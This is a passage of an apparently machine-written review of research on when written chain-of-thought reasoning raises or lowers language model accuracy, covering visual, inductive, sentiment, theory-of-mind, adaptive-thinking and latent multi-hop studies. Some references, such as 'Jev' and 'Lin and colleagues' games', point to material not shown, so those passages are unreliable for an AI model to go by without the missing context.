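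On the vehicles, GPT-4o with chain-of-thought stopped improving at about eight right out of ten, the score it would get by following the general rule. When Liu and colleagues firmly instructed it to match licence plates, it learned as fast as it did without reasoning. The model could therefore learn the list while writing out steps, but by default it wrote about the wrong feature.

### Why the other three tasks came out differently

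Liu and colleagues explain the split by which limits people and models share. Language describes faces and complex grammars poorly, and it favours simple general rules. Both problems affect a model that reasons in words. The difficulties in the other three tasks depend more on human limits.

In one task, people became worse at recognising a contradiction after explaining how both statements could be true. The participants had no training in logic, whereas models are trained on a lot of it. Chain-of-thought raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.2 to 93.9 percent on one set of problems. In another task, people judge how water will move in a tilted cup better by imagining the movement than by describing it. Models have no such experience, and reasoning made no significant difference. The last task was to choose the best of four apartments from a long list of features. People had only seconds to read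 each fact, but the whole list stayed available to models, and reasoning mostly helped.

The explanation is plausible, but some results don't fit it. With reasoning, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 4 to 8 points on the two larger sets of logic questions, and Llama 3.1 70B did much worse on the apartments because it often failed to return an answer. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that adapting these tasks may have removed what makes them hard for people.

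"Mind Your Step (by Step)" tested whether psychology is a good guide to where reasoning fails by comparing its 50 results with random samples from 378 of Sprague and colleagues' comparisons. None of the 100,000 samples had as large an average loss in accuracy. But the 50 results come from only six tasks, so they aren't independent and the test overstates the certainty.

Nobody seems to have repeated the six tasks on newer models. The closest follow-up is *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, by Apsel and Jones (2026), which used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. If people pick up stereotypes through the same kind of statistical learning they use to learn artificial grammars, reasoning should weaken stereotyped associations too. Apsel and Jones asked models, for example, to match words about careers or family with men's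 or women's names. A score of 1 means every match follows the stereotype, and 0 means no bias.

With reasoning, the score fell from 0.59 to 0.18 for Claude and from 0.41 to 0.13 for OpenAI's models, but it hardly changed for Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. Reasoning also didn't reduce associations unrelated to social groups, such as the negative tone that "cause" picks up from phrases about damage and illness, so it doesn't seem to suppress statistical associations in general. This weakens one explanation of the grammar result, which still needs to be replicated directly.

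### Describing a picture and then trusting the description

Questions about where things are in a picture also require a model to put visual information into words. In *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 13 sets of such questions. Chain-of-thought lowered accuracy by about 3 points on average. In five GPT models tested separately, it changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points in either direction.

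The losses are unlikely to be due to models running out of tokens, because the limit was 32,768. GThinker, a model trained to reason about images, scored 23 points lower when told to answer directly, but this was because it often produced garbled output, which distorted the comparison in favour of reasoning. Six of the other seven models trained to reason about images scored higher without reasoning, each by less than 2 points.

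Kancheti and colleagues then replaced every picture with a plain grey one and added the option "Cannot determine from the image". Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose this option 76.4 percent of the time when it answered directly, but 43.4 percent after reasoning. Another model, asked about a cave and some trees, gave coordinates for a cave entrance that wasn't there.

*Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (Zhang, 2026) went furthest in separating the possible causes of the accuracy loss. Chain-of-thought significantly lowered accuracy in six of eight open models, by 1.4 to 9.2 points. Filler of the same length, placed in a separate turn before the answer, changed accuracy by at most 2.3 points, so extra text alone didn't explain the loss. Showing the picture again after the reasoning recovered less than a point, so the models hadn't simply lost track of it.

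Zhang then kept a model's reasoning, without its conclusion, and replaced the photograph with its mirror image, swapping left and right. On a scale where 100 means the answer always follows the picture, direct answers from seven models averaged 70. With the old reasoning in place, the average was 3. The models did not use the picture to override any of the 125 false descriptions. In another test, on overlapping shapes, Zhang corrected the first claim the model wrote. This raised accuracy in five of six models to 14 to 35 points above that of direct answers.

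These changes show that the models' answers depended mostly on the text they had written and little on the image. Zhang also examined 3,014 questions about overlapping shapes that models answered correctly without written reasoning but incorrectly with it. In 57 percent of them, the last relation the model stated before its conclusion was false. In another 24 percent, that relation was true but the model drew the wrong conclusion from it. In the rest, the model stated no relation.

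The information needed for a correct description was often still in the network. In three models, a simple classifier could recover the true order of the shapes from internal activity with about 90 percent accuracy, even as the model wrote a relation between them. Better models can avoid the problem. Reasoning didn't hurt any of the six leading closed models that Zhang tested, and Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and Gemini-4-Argon followed the new picture when it contradicted their earlier text.

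### Mistakes that carry over from step to step

In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave models short records of games and asked them to work out the rules. The games included versions of chess, poker, blackjack and a dice game. Some rules were ordinary and others were invented, such as one that let a chess piece move any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. GPT-4o judged whether each rule a model proposed matched the real one.

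Most models identified the ordinary rules more than 90 percent of the time. On one of the invented chess rules, non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55 to 65 percent, while the reasoning models scored below 25 percent. This gap can't be attributed to reasoning alone, because the two groups were different models and some differed greatly in size. The version of DeepSeek-R1 tested had only 32 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-V3.

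Jin and colleagues propose a model of how mistakes spread. If e is the distance between the model's current belief and the right answer, then after step k

eₖ = (1 − γₖαₖ)eₖ₋₁ − γₖεₖ.

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is how far the model's belief moves at each step. α is the relevance of the question the model generates, from 1 for a well-chosen question to −1 for a misleading one, and ε is random error in answering it. With γ = 0.5 and no random error, a well-chosen question halves the distance to the answer, an irrelevant one leaves it unchanged, and a misleading one with α = −0.5 increases it by a quarter.

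From this, Jin and colleagues derive an ideal number of steps, after which the expected error rises again. But the equation doesn't produce this rise if every step is equally reliable. Suppose that γ is 0.5, α is 1, the random error has a variance of 1 and the squared error starts at 16. The expected squared error is then 4.25 after one step, 1.31 after two and 0.58 after three, and it levels off at 0.33. The error can fall and then rise only if something changes between steps, such as later questions being less relevant than earlier ones.

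The analysis of failed attempts also gives little support to excessive length as the main cause. Two people classified each failure, and mistakes in deciding when to stop made up less than 8 percent in every game. About 80 percent or more were mistakes in answering a question the model had set itself. The most common kind, which accounted for 40 to 61 percent of failures, was doing arithmetic where it made no sense, such as with card suits or chess pieces.

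Three changes to the prompts improved the results: giving the model a fixed plan for finding rules, giving it worked examples that avoided arithmetic, and limiting it to 1,000 tokens. With all three, the reasoning models did better than the ordinary ones in most games. Reasoning itself is therefore unlikely to be the cause of the lower accuracy, although the ordinary models didn't get the same help. Jin and colleagues also didn't test what happens when they correct a single step and let the model continue, as Zhang did with images, so they haven't directly shown how much harm an early mistake does.

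Accuracy can also fall in long reasoning chains for other reasons. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes earlier work that attributes the drop to errors at each step, whose rate depends on how hard the step is. The paper instead proposes that the errors come from limited attention capacity. Either explanation could account for lower accuracy in long chains, so a link between length and failure doesn't show which is right. Hard questions also tend to produce both long reasoning and wrong answers.

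### Abandoning a first answer

Listeners who hear "some boys play" usually conclude that not all of them do, although the sentence would still be literally true if all of them played. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models which conclusion the speaker intended, and stopped the models' reasoning at different points to see when the answer changed.

Qwen3-8B chose the everyday reading of "some" about 39 percent of the time with no thinking, about 76 percent after 128 tokens of thinking, and about 17 percent after 1,024 tokens. The model therefore often adopted the everyday reading early in its reasoning and rejected it later. Thinking shifted the reading of "some" or "or" towards strict logic in 30 of 40 open models and away from it in four.

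Both readings are allowed here, so the shift isn't always a loss of accuracy. But forcing models to answer early could show whether they abandon correct answers on other tasks. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) uses this method to track how answers change between right and wrong as reasoning continues past the first correct solution.

Some errors in judging sentiment may arise this way. In *Task Complexity Matters*, Huang and Wang (2026) tested seven models with thinking on and off, both with no examples and with the number of examples that worked best. This gives 14 comparisons for each set of texts. The last two columns show the average change in F1 score, in points.

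| Texts | Possible labels | Thinking helped | No examples | Best number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 9 of 14 | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| Product reviews | 5 | 6 of 14 | +0.5 | −3.0 |
| Online comments, by emotion | 27 | 12 of 14 | +4.3 | +3.4 |

Reasoning clearly helped most on the task with 27 emotions, where the only two losses came from the smallest model. The evidence that it hurts simpler judgments is weaker. On product reviews, it helped some models by up to 12 points and hurt others by up to 10. On film reviews, it made little difference. Huang and Wang conclude that reasoning harms simple sentiment analysis, but their conclusion depends mostly on comparisons between reasoning models and separate ordinary models. The ordinary models did better in all ten comparisons on film reviews and eight of ten on product reviews.

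Huang and Wang also read some of the responses. When a film review was clearly positive, thinking models often discussed a minor complaint at length, such as a weak subplot, and occasionally changed the label. The same attention to detail can help a model tell disappointment from sadness. But Huang and Wang didn't make the models answer before they finished reasoning, so it isn't certain that the models had the right label before they changed it.

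Written reasoning can also lower accuracy at recognizing palindromes, words that read the same in both directions. Palindromes are hard for language models because one token can contain several letters. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B with thinking on and off. Thinking raised accuracy from 91.9 to 95.5 percent when the prompt contained no examples, but lowered it from 95.2 to 88.6 percent when the prompt contained four. In almost all the additional errors, the model rejected a real palindrome.

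Answer format can't explain this loss, because the marking program could read every answer. The examples contained only questions and answers, so they may have changed how the model reasoned, but Larni and colleagues didn't test this. Gemma4-31B did about equally well with thinking on or off on this and three other character tasks.

Thinking doesn't always turn a model's correct answers into wrong ones. On the 77 official questions from the law school admission test that Ku used, neither GPT-5 nor Claude Opus 4 missed a question with thinking that it got right without thinking, although both made few mistakes in either mode.

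### Unfinished and unreadable answers

The largest loss on film reviews in Huang and Wang's study is probably due to answer format. Without examples, DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.0 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 97.9, but with examples both scored 99.3. The examples showed the required form of the answer, and there is no other obvious reason why a model that can judge almost every review correctly would score so much lower without them.

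A similar problem may affect medical coding. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) tested Qwen3 models on assigning standard codes to German tumour diagnoses. Thinking often lowered the share of exactly correct codes, although it slightly raised the share that were partly correct. In some cases it also produced more invalid answers. Formatting errors can't fully explain the lower accuracy, though, because fewer malformed answers didn't always mean more correct codes.

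Token limits matter most for the results on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared nine models on three sets of questions. HiToM tests beliefs about other people's beliefs, up to four levels deep. ToMATO uses conversations, and ToMBench covers a wider range of mental states. The two Qwen3 models can each be compared with and without written reasoning, using the same weights.

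| Questions | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | Qwen3-8B, thinking on | Qwen3-32B, thinking off | Qwen3-32B, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 55.8 | 48.1 | 58.6 | 68.0 |
| ToMATO | 70.5 | 64.8 | 73.2 | 71.4 |
| ToMBench | 67.4 | 72.9 | 75.4 | 77.5 |

Gong and colleagues argue that long reasoning makes models worse at understanding people. On HiToM, DeepSeek-R1's errors were concentrated in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters. But the researchers had set a limit of 2,048 tokens (roughly 8,000 characters of English) wherever they could, so many of these responses may have stopped before the model gave an answer.

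Their other experiments are consistent with this. When they stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its score on HiToM rose to 70.6 percent, well above its score with thinking off. Raising o3's reasoning effort from lowest to highest lowered its score from 83.8 to 69.3 percent. Some of that drop may be due to more unfinished answers, if o3's hidden reasoning counted towards the limit.

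Removing the answer options raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 54.9 to 69.1 percent. Gong and colleagues think the options led the model to look for a matching answer instead of working one out. But some questions had 15 options, and a model that considers each in turn will also use more tokens.

Shorter reasoning often helped on HiToM. A prompt to reason step by step raised DeepSeek-V3's score from 66.5 to 72.3 percent, so written reasoning seems able to help with questions about beliefs. The losses on ToMATO are harder to attribute to the limit on response length, because DeepSeek-R1's errors there were less concentrated in long responses. With thinking capped at 1,000 tokens, Qwen3-32B scored 72.8 percent on ToMATO, almost as high as with thinking off. Gong and colleagues could measure how much of the remaining loss comes from the reasoning itself by raising the length limit and counting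 the unfinished answers.

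## Deciding when a model should reason

A system that used written reasoning only where it helps would use less compute and sometimes be more accurate, but it would have to predict how much reasoning would help before doing it.

Suppose a service receives 1,000 questions, 300 of them mathematical, and reasoning adds 500 tokens to each response. Suppose also that reasoning raises accuracy by 28 points on the mathematical questions and by 1 point on the rest, close to the gains Sprague and colleagues measured for mathematics and commonsense.

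| Policy | Extra right answers | Extra tokens | Tokens per extra right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason about everything | 91 | 500,000 | 5,495 |
| Reason about 300 random questions | 27 | 150,000 | 5,495 |
| Reason about mathematics only | 84 | 150,000 | 1,786 |

Extending reasoning to the other 700 questions brings 7 more right answers and uses 50,000 tokens for each additional one. At $10 per million tokens, that is 50 cents per additional right answer, a low price for a question about a drug dose but a high one for a pub quiz question. Reasoning is worth its price when gv > cT, where g is the expected gain in accuracy, v the value of a right answer, c the price of a token and T the number of extra tokens. Some sorting mistakes do more harm than others. If the service mistakes 30 of the mathematical questions for ordinary ones, it loses 8.4 right answers, more than the 7 it would gain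 by reasoning about all 700 others.

### Leaving the choice to the user

The simplest solution is to let the user turn thinking on or off. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's developers trained one model on examples with and without thinking, so that a user can add "/think" or "/no_think" to a prompt. In the examples without thinking, the block reserved for thoughts was empty, so the model learned to answer directly after an empty block. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that placing an empty block at the start of the response therefore turns thinking off.

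Qwen3 can also answer after incomplete thinking, although its developers never trained it to. Users can therefore set a token limit, and when the model reaches it, the system stops the thinking and tells the model to answer. Small models may need such a limit. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) found that 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 sometimes never stopped thinking, and the testers imposed a limit of 32,000 tokens.

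Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B has a similar switch and uses slow thinking unless the user chooses otherwise. *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for both modes, including these:

| Test | Fast | Slow | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (hard competition mathematics) | 30.6 | 87.3 | +56.7 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 36.5 | 84.7 | +48.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 27.4 | 63.9 | +36.5 |
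| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 61.8 | 71.2 | +9.4 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 85.4 | 94.3 | +8.9 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 86.5 | 91.1 | +4.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 84.4 | 84.7 | +0.3 |
| ComplexFuncBench (calling software tools) | 74.0 | 61.2 | −12.8 |

Tencent describes the fast mode as a short chain-of-thought, so it still involves some reasoning, which may be why it does so well on MATH. A rule like "think about mathematics" would be crude, since the difference between the modes is six times as large on one of the two mathematics tests as on the other.

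The limit on thinking tokens can matter as much as whether thinking is on. In *Sanzaru* (2026), teams of models with different information deal with a bomb that can change as they act. Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 20.4 percent of games with thinking off, 30.6 percent with up to 4,096 tokens of thinking and 59.7 percent with no limit. With limited thinking, fewer teams ran out of time, but more took a wrong action. Thinking made little difference in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), where Qwen3-32B scored 98.5 out of 100 with it off and 99.2 with it on. The experimenters left it off to save time and computation.

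Many users also ask models to reason step by step, even when the models already do. In a Wharton School study, *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested this on 198 doctoral-level science questions, asking each one 25 times per prompt. They compared "Think step by step" with an instruction to answer directly, without thinking. The step-by-step prompt raised the average scores of the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini by about 3 points and lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 3.3. It also made responses take 20 to 80 percent longer.

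This result concerns only the instruction, since reasoning models probably reason without showing it under either prompt. For five non-reasoning models, the instruction raised average scores by 4.4 to 13.5 points. But for three of the five, it lowered the share of questions answered correctly on all 25 attempts, by 17.2 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Someone who needs the right answer every time might therefore prefer the direct prompt, even where the instruction raises the average score.

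### Training the model to choose

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to teach a model when to think. They reward right answers but subtract a penalty for length, so the model gets the most reward by thinking only when this improves its chance of a right answer enough to outweigh the penalty. This applies the rule above, with the developers choosing the size of the penalty.

In *AdaThinking-E*, the model chooses whether to think by generating a single token, and experimenters can insert that token to force either mode. On questions about documents, letting the model choose worked at least as well as making it always think or never think.

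*Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) describes a model that skipped thinking on up to 77.6 percent of MATH-500 problems but thought more often on the harder AIME problems. Its answers were more accurate without thinking than with it. The paper takes this as a sign that the model chose well, but the same pattern would appear if the model merely skipped thinking on easy problems. Better evidence is that, at every level of difficulty, the trained model outperformed the original model both when the original always thought and when it never did, although the training may have improved the model's answers in other ways.

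An agent that acts in many steps can choose how deeply to reason at each one. *Think Fast and Slow* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to pick among four depths of reasoning while doing simulated household tasks. The trained model completed 92.5 percent of the tasks, using 1,739 tokens per task. A version that always used the deepest level completed 86.5 percent with 4,641 tokens per task, and one that always used the shallowest completed 76.5 percent with 357.

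### Answering first and reasoning if unsure

A third approach needs no extra training. The model answers directly, the system measures the model's confidence, and the model reasons only if it falls below a threshold. In *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared four ways to measure confidence.

One is perplexity, which for an answer of T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T is

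exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_T)/T).

If the answer is a single letter with probability 0.8, its perplexity is 1/0.8 = 1.25, and higher values mean less confidence. The margin is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, so it is 0.65 if the second has probability 0.15. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "true" when prompted to judge whether its own answer is true or false. The last measure is a number from 0 to 1 that the model generates when prompted to rate its confidence.

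Lewis-Lim and colleagues used a tenth of the questions to find the threshold that led to the least reasoning while keeping accuracy within a point of that from always reasoning, then applied it to the rest. The table shows the measure that saved the most reasoning for each model across seven sets of questions.

| Model | Always direct (%) | Always reasoning (%) | Best measure | Questions reasoned about (%) | Change in accuracy (points) | Reasoning tokens saved (%) |
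|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 54.1 | 79.9 | Margin | 68.1 | −0.8 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.8 | 83.8 | P(True) | 73.8 | −1.0 | 19 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8 | 79.1 | P(True) | 90.8 | −0.7 | 7 |

GPT-OSS-20B skipped reasoning on almost a third of the questions but saved only 13 percent of the tokens, probably because it would have reasoned only briefly about the questions where its confidence was high. No confidence measure worked for every model. P(True) was best for Qwen3-32B but often did worse than choosing questions at random for GPT-OSS-20B. On Qwen3-8B, no measure consistently beat random choice.

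A perfect selector that used reasoning only when the direct answer was wrong would have used it on 32 to 46 percent of questions. It would also have been 4 to 5 points more accurate than always reasoning, because it would have kept the correct direct answers that reasoning changes to wrong ones. Some of those answers were presumably lucky guesses, so a selector based on confidence should not be expected to keep them.

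Even this selector would waste effort, because the models got 12 to 16 percent of questions wrong both with and without reasoning. Low confidence shows that a direct answer may be wrong, but the decision should depend on whether reasoning would correct it.

### A benchmark for too much and too little thinking

*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models think briefly about easy questions and at length about hard ones. For the easy part, Llama 4 Maverick wrote questions and answers in 72 domains, from mechanics to history, and then answered each question eight more times. The benchmark includes the 1,327 questions on which all eight answers matched the original, plus 133 easy mathematics problems.

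The hard part contains eleven kinds of puzzle, such as finding the shortest path through a maze, and 60 problems from mathematics competitions. The puzzles were selected because a small model with thinking, Qwen3-1.7B, beat a far larger one without it, Qwen3-235B, by more than 10 points on them.

Thinking adds little in the 72 domains because the selected questions are ones a model gets right every time without it. The result might differ for harder questions in the same domains, so the benchmark separates easy questions from hard puzzles, not some subjects from others.

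A correct answer to an easy question earns 1 − T/1,000 points, where T is the number of thinking tokens, or zero if T is 1,000 or more. A correct answer after 250 tokens earns 0.75. The score on the hard part is accuracy. The overall score is 2ab/(a + b), where a and b are the scores on the two parts, so it is low if either score is low. GPT-4o scored 95.3 on the easy part and 9.8 on the hard part, for an overall score of 17.8.

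These are some of the results from October 2025, when Aggarwal and colleagues had tested 33 models:

| Model | Right on easy part (%) | Thinking tokens on easy part | Easy score | Hard score | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97.5 | 235 | 78.6 | 65.0 | 71.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.1 | 154 | 83.3 | 57.9 | 68.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 99.3 | 706 | 71.3 | 58.3 | 64.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no thinking | 97.4 | 0 | 97.4 | 32.1 | 48.3 |
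| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 98.3 | 1,632 | 14.6 | 55.5 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, no thinking | 96.9 | 0 | 96.7 | 18.9 | 31.7 |

Thinking still raised accuracy on the easy questions, by 1.9 points for Sonnet 4 and 4.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B. In the score, the thinking tokens outweigh those gains, but some users would weigh them differently.

Aggarwal and colleagues also tried a router, a separate model that turns Qwen3's thinking off for questions it judges simple and on for those it judges complex. It raised the overall score from about 24 in either fixed mode to 46.9, compared with 61.2 for perfect sorting. The router kept most of the accuracy on hard puzzles (41.7 out of 45.9 percent) but still spent an average of 876 tokens on easy questions, so it sent too many of them to the thinking mode. That may be the better kind of error, given how much harm missed hard questions do in the worked example.

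Training that shortens reasoning was riskier. Six combinations of models and methods all saved tokens on easy questions, but five lost accuracy on hard ones, by up to 13 points. The exception, AdaptThink, cut one model's thinking on easy questions by 82 percent and slightly improved its score on hard ones. It saved only 37 percent outside mathematics, so shorter reasoning learned in one subject may not carry over fully to others. Simply telling Qwen3 models not to overthink saved 23 percent of the tokens on easy questions without reducing accuracy, but lowered accuracy on hard questions by about a point.

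### Task type, difficulty and confidence

The type of task is the most dependable signal of whether a model should reason, when that type is defined specifically enough. On a larger set of 1,037 law school admission questions, Ku again found that thinking helped mainly with logical reasoning, where it raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy by 3.9 points, compared with 0.2 points in reading comprehension.

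Direct answers may also suit one-off judgments. In *S1Arena-MM*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 33 models on questions about images, video and sound, such as whether a pedestrian is about to cross the road. With up to 2,048 tokens of thinking, the best text-writing models became only slightly more accurate than the best models that, like Jev, return probabilities in a single pass. Thinking also made most models' probabilities less reliable, which is a drawback for systems that act on those probabilities.

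It is harder to tell whether a model should reason when a task requires a long series of decisions. In the text-based tests in *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), small single-pass models rarely succeeded when each action changed the situation, and large language models succeeded most often. But in Lin and colleagues' games, three single-pass models built on a 27-billion-parameter base did far better than any other model with thinking off. For these tasks, a capable base model may matter more than written reasoning steps.

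Within a type of task, a question's difficulty helps predict whether reasoning will improve the answer, as the two mathematics tests for Hunyuan show. This holds only up to a point, because reasoning doesn't help with questions that are beyond the model. For factual recall, a question's apparent complexity was a poor predictor of the gain from reasoning. Models' own estimates of difficulty also seem to depend on superficial features. Aggarwal and colleagues found that models reasoned longest about questions with numerical answers, even simple factual ones, and that each irrelevant answer option added about 42 tokens.

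The question alone cannot determine how long a model should think. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) sampled 16 chains of reasoning per question from six models and made the models answer at intervals along the way. On average, 41 to 74 percent of a model's thinking came after its accuracy peaked, but this share varied substantially between attempts at the same question. These figures overstate the wasted thinking, because the peaks were chosen in hindsight and some were due to chance.

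### Training reasoning into direct answers

Developers can avoid choosing when a model should reason if the model learns to give its reasoned answers directly. Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, compare this to driving a route, which takes conscious effort only until it becomes familiar. They had Llama 2 70B answer unlabelled questions several times using intermediate text, and kept the consistent answers. They then discarded the intermediate text and trained the same model to go straight from question to answer.

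The distilled methods included rephrasing the question, removing biased material from it, and judging two responses criterion by criterion. Only the last row of the table is for ordinary chain-of-thought. The figures are percentages.

| Task | Direct answer | With intermediate text | Direct answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | 30.0 | 44.5 | 98.0 |
| Following a series of coin flips | 56.1 | 77.2 | 75.7 |
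| Factual questions with a misleading opinion | 51.6 | 76.0 | 81.3 |
| Choosing the better response (agreement with people) | 32.0 | 49.1 | 58.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.6 | 52.8 | 7.1 |

Judging is the clearest success. The trained model wrote 4 tokens instead of about 2,100, and it changed its verdict less often when the two responses swapped places. The last-letter result is less impressive than it looks, because training the model on its own consistent direct answers already raised accuracy to 69.5 percent. On coin flips, the trained model still wrote 50 tokens per response, far more than a yes or no requires, so it may have kept some of the reasoning steps.

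Distillation failed completely on GSM8K. About 43 percent of the training answers were wrong, but that is unlikely to be the whole reason, since most were right and the model still learned nothing useful. The theorems on network depth suggest that it also failed because word problems consist of dependent steps that differ from one problem to another. By contrast, whether a coin ends heads up depends only on its starting side and on whether the number of flips is odd, which a network can work out in parallel. Ignoring an opinion or weighing several criteria needn't involve a long chain of steps either.

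Yet GSM8K problems are short, and newer models answer many of them directly. In *Post-Reasoning*, direct accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 11 percent for Llama 3.1 8B to 61 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper also reports that telling a model to answer first and then justify its answer usually made the answer more accurate. This raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on one school competition from 19.8 to 28.7 percent. On problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, however, none of the 13 models exceeded 17 percent with either prompt.

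Reasoning may also be easier to shorten in models that have already learned to reason. Jiang, Lu and colleagues report in *Teach Small Models to Reason by Curriculum Distillation* that reasoning models can learn from their own reasoning to solve hard problems almost as briefly as a model that answers directly, while ordinary models collapse when they have to rely on theirs. Whether a problem needs written steps therefore depends on the model as well as the task, and long calculations still need them most.

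## Reasoning that is not written down and written reasoning that does no work

A model that answers directly may still have inferred its answer, because its layers can do a lot of computation before it writes the first token. When a model does write out its steps, some of them may not affect the answer, which can stay the same after someone changes a step. The reasoning gain measures only what the written reasoning adds to accuracy, so it can't show whether a task required inference.

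### Looking for unwritten reasoning

The usual test for unwritten reasoning is to ask for an immediate answer to a question that the model is unlikely to have memorised, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Few pages, if any, connect Tesla's age with radon, so a model that answers "radon" at once has probably worked out the number 86 without writing it down.

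Researchers can also probe a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that its layers compute for each token, by training a small classifier to predict something from them. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) used a probe to predict whether a chain-of-thought would end in the right answer, and it did well even before the model had written any tokens. The model may already have worked out part of the solution by then, but the probe could also succeed just by detecting how hard the question is.

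Early tests found that models did little reasoning they didn't write down, and the models that Balesni and colleagues trained mostly couldn't combine newly learned facts without writing out the steps. In January 2023, Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without written steps, and he proposed two questions to test this by 2026. The first is the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death, which is 92 + 76 = 168. The second is which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube, and the answer is lead (76 + 6 = 82).

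### Linking facts without writing

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tried both questions on newer models in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered the first correctly in all 128 attempts. On the second, Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly about 80 percent of the time with some help from the prompt, and Opus 4.5 never did.

Greenblatt also built a larger set of questions like the one about Tesla, using facts about elements, ages at death, American states, and winners of Oscars and Nobel Prizes. He designed it so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5 percent. GPT-4, answering directly, got 9.7 percent of the questions with two links right and 3.9 percent of those with three. Claude Opus 4 got 31 and 7 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro got 60 and 34 percent. With four links, every model was at or near chance.

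The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because users can't turn off that model's reasoning. To prevent it from reasoning, Greenblatt wrote the start of its response, and he counted an answer as wrong if any reasoning came back with it. There is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned anyway and the service didn't return the text. Opus 4, whose reasoning can be turned off, did about three times as well as GPT-4 on two links. Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4, so progress hasn't been steady.

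These results limit the locality account, which holds that a model needs written steps to connect facts from separate training documents. Hardly any document would connect the atomic number of technetium with the winner of a Nobel Prize, yet Gemini 3 Pro answers most questions of this kind without written steps. Answering directly is evidently harder when the facts appear in separate documents, but still possible, and how much harder depends on the model.

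The order of the operations also matters. In Gao's first question, a model can look up both numbers at the same time and then add them. In the second, it can't look up the element until it has the sum. Greenblatt wrote about 300 similar questions of each kind. Opus 4.5 answered 85.7 percent of the sums correctly but only 7.3 percent of the questions that went on to ask for the element. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89.0 to 36.0 percent. Adding one dependent step greatly reduced accuracy, as the theorems on network depth would lead us to expect.

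Depth limits the model, but so does having to retrieve each fact from its weights. When Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 tables listing every fact it might need, and repeated the question and the tables, it answered all the questions with two or three links and more than three quarters of those with four. With the tables in the prompt, the model only had to match strings of text.

### Calculating without writing

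Direct calculation is hard to test on well-known mathematics problems because a model may have memorised the answers. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve (no-CoT) math performance*, Greenblatt reports that Opus 4.5 correctly answered 80 to 90 percent of the problems in several popular competition sets without written reasoning, and did about as well on the hard ones as on the easy ones. A model that was calculating should fail more often on harder problems. The direct scores on MATH in earlier comparisons may therefore include some recall.

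He assembled 907 easier problems from less familiar sources, mainly American middle-school and Hungarian high-school competitions. Opus 4.5 did worse on the harder ones. It solved 45 percent of the problems within its layers, without writing any reasoning, and about twice as many, 91 percent, when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning.

The model directly solved a problem that asks how many ways there are to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs. A short formula gives the answer, 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105. The model failed on a problem that asks how many three-digit palindromes are multiples of 11. The answer is eight, and the easiest way to find it is to keep a list of candidates.

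*Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (Greenblatt, 2025) measured how hard a math problem models can solve without written reasoning. It used the time a strong high-school competitor would need for problems that the model gets right half the time. This time was 3.5 minutes for Opus 4.5 and had been doubling about every nine months. Opus 4.5 itself estimated the human times, so the figure in minutes is rough.

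### Why meaningless text can help

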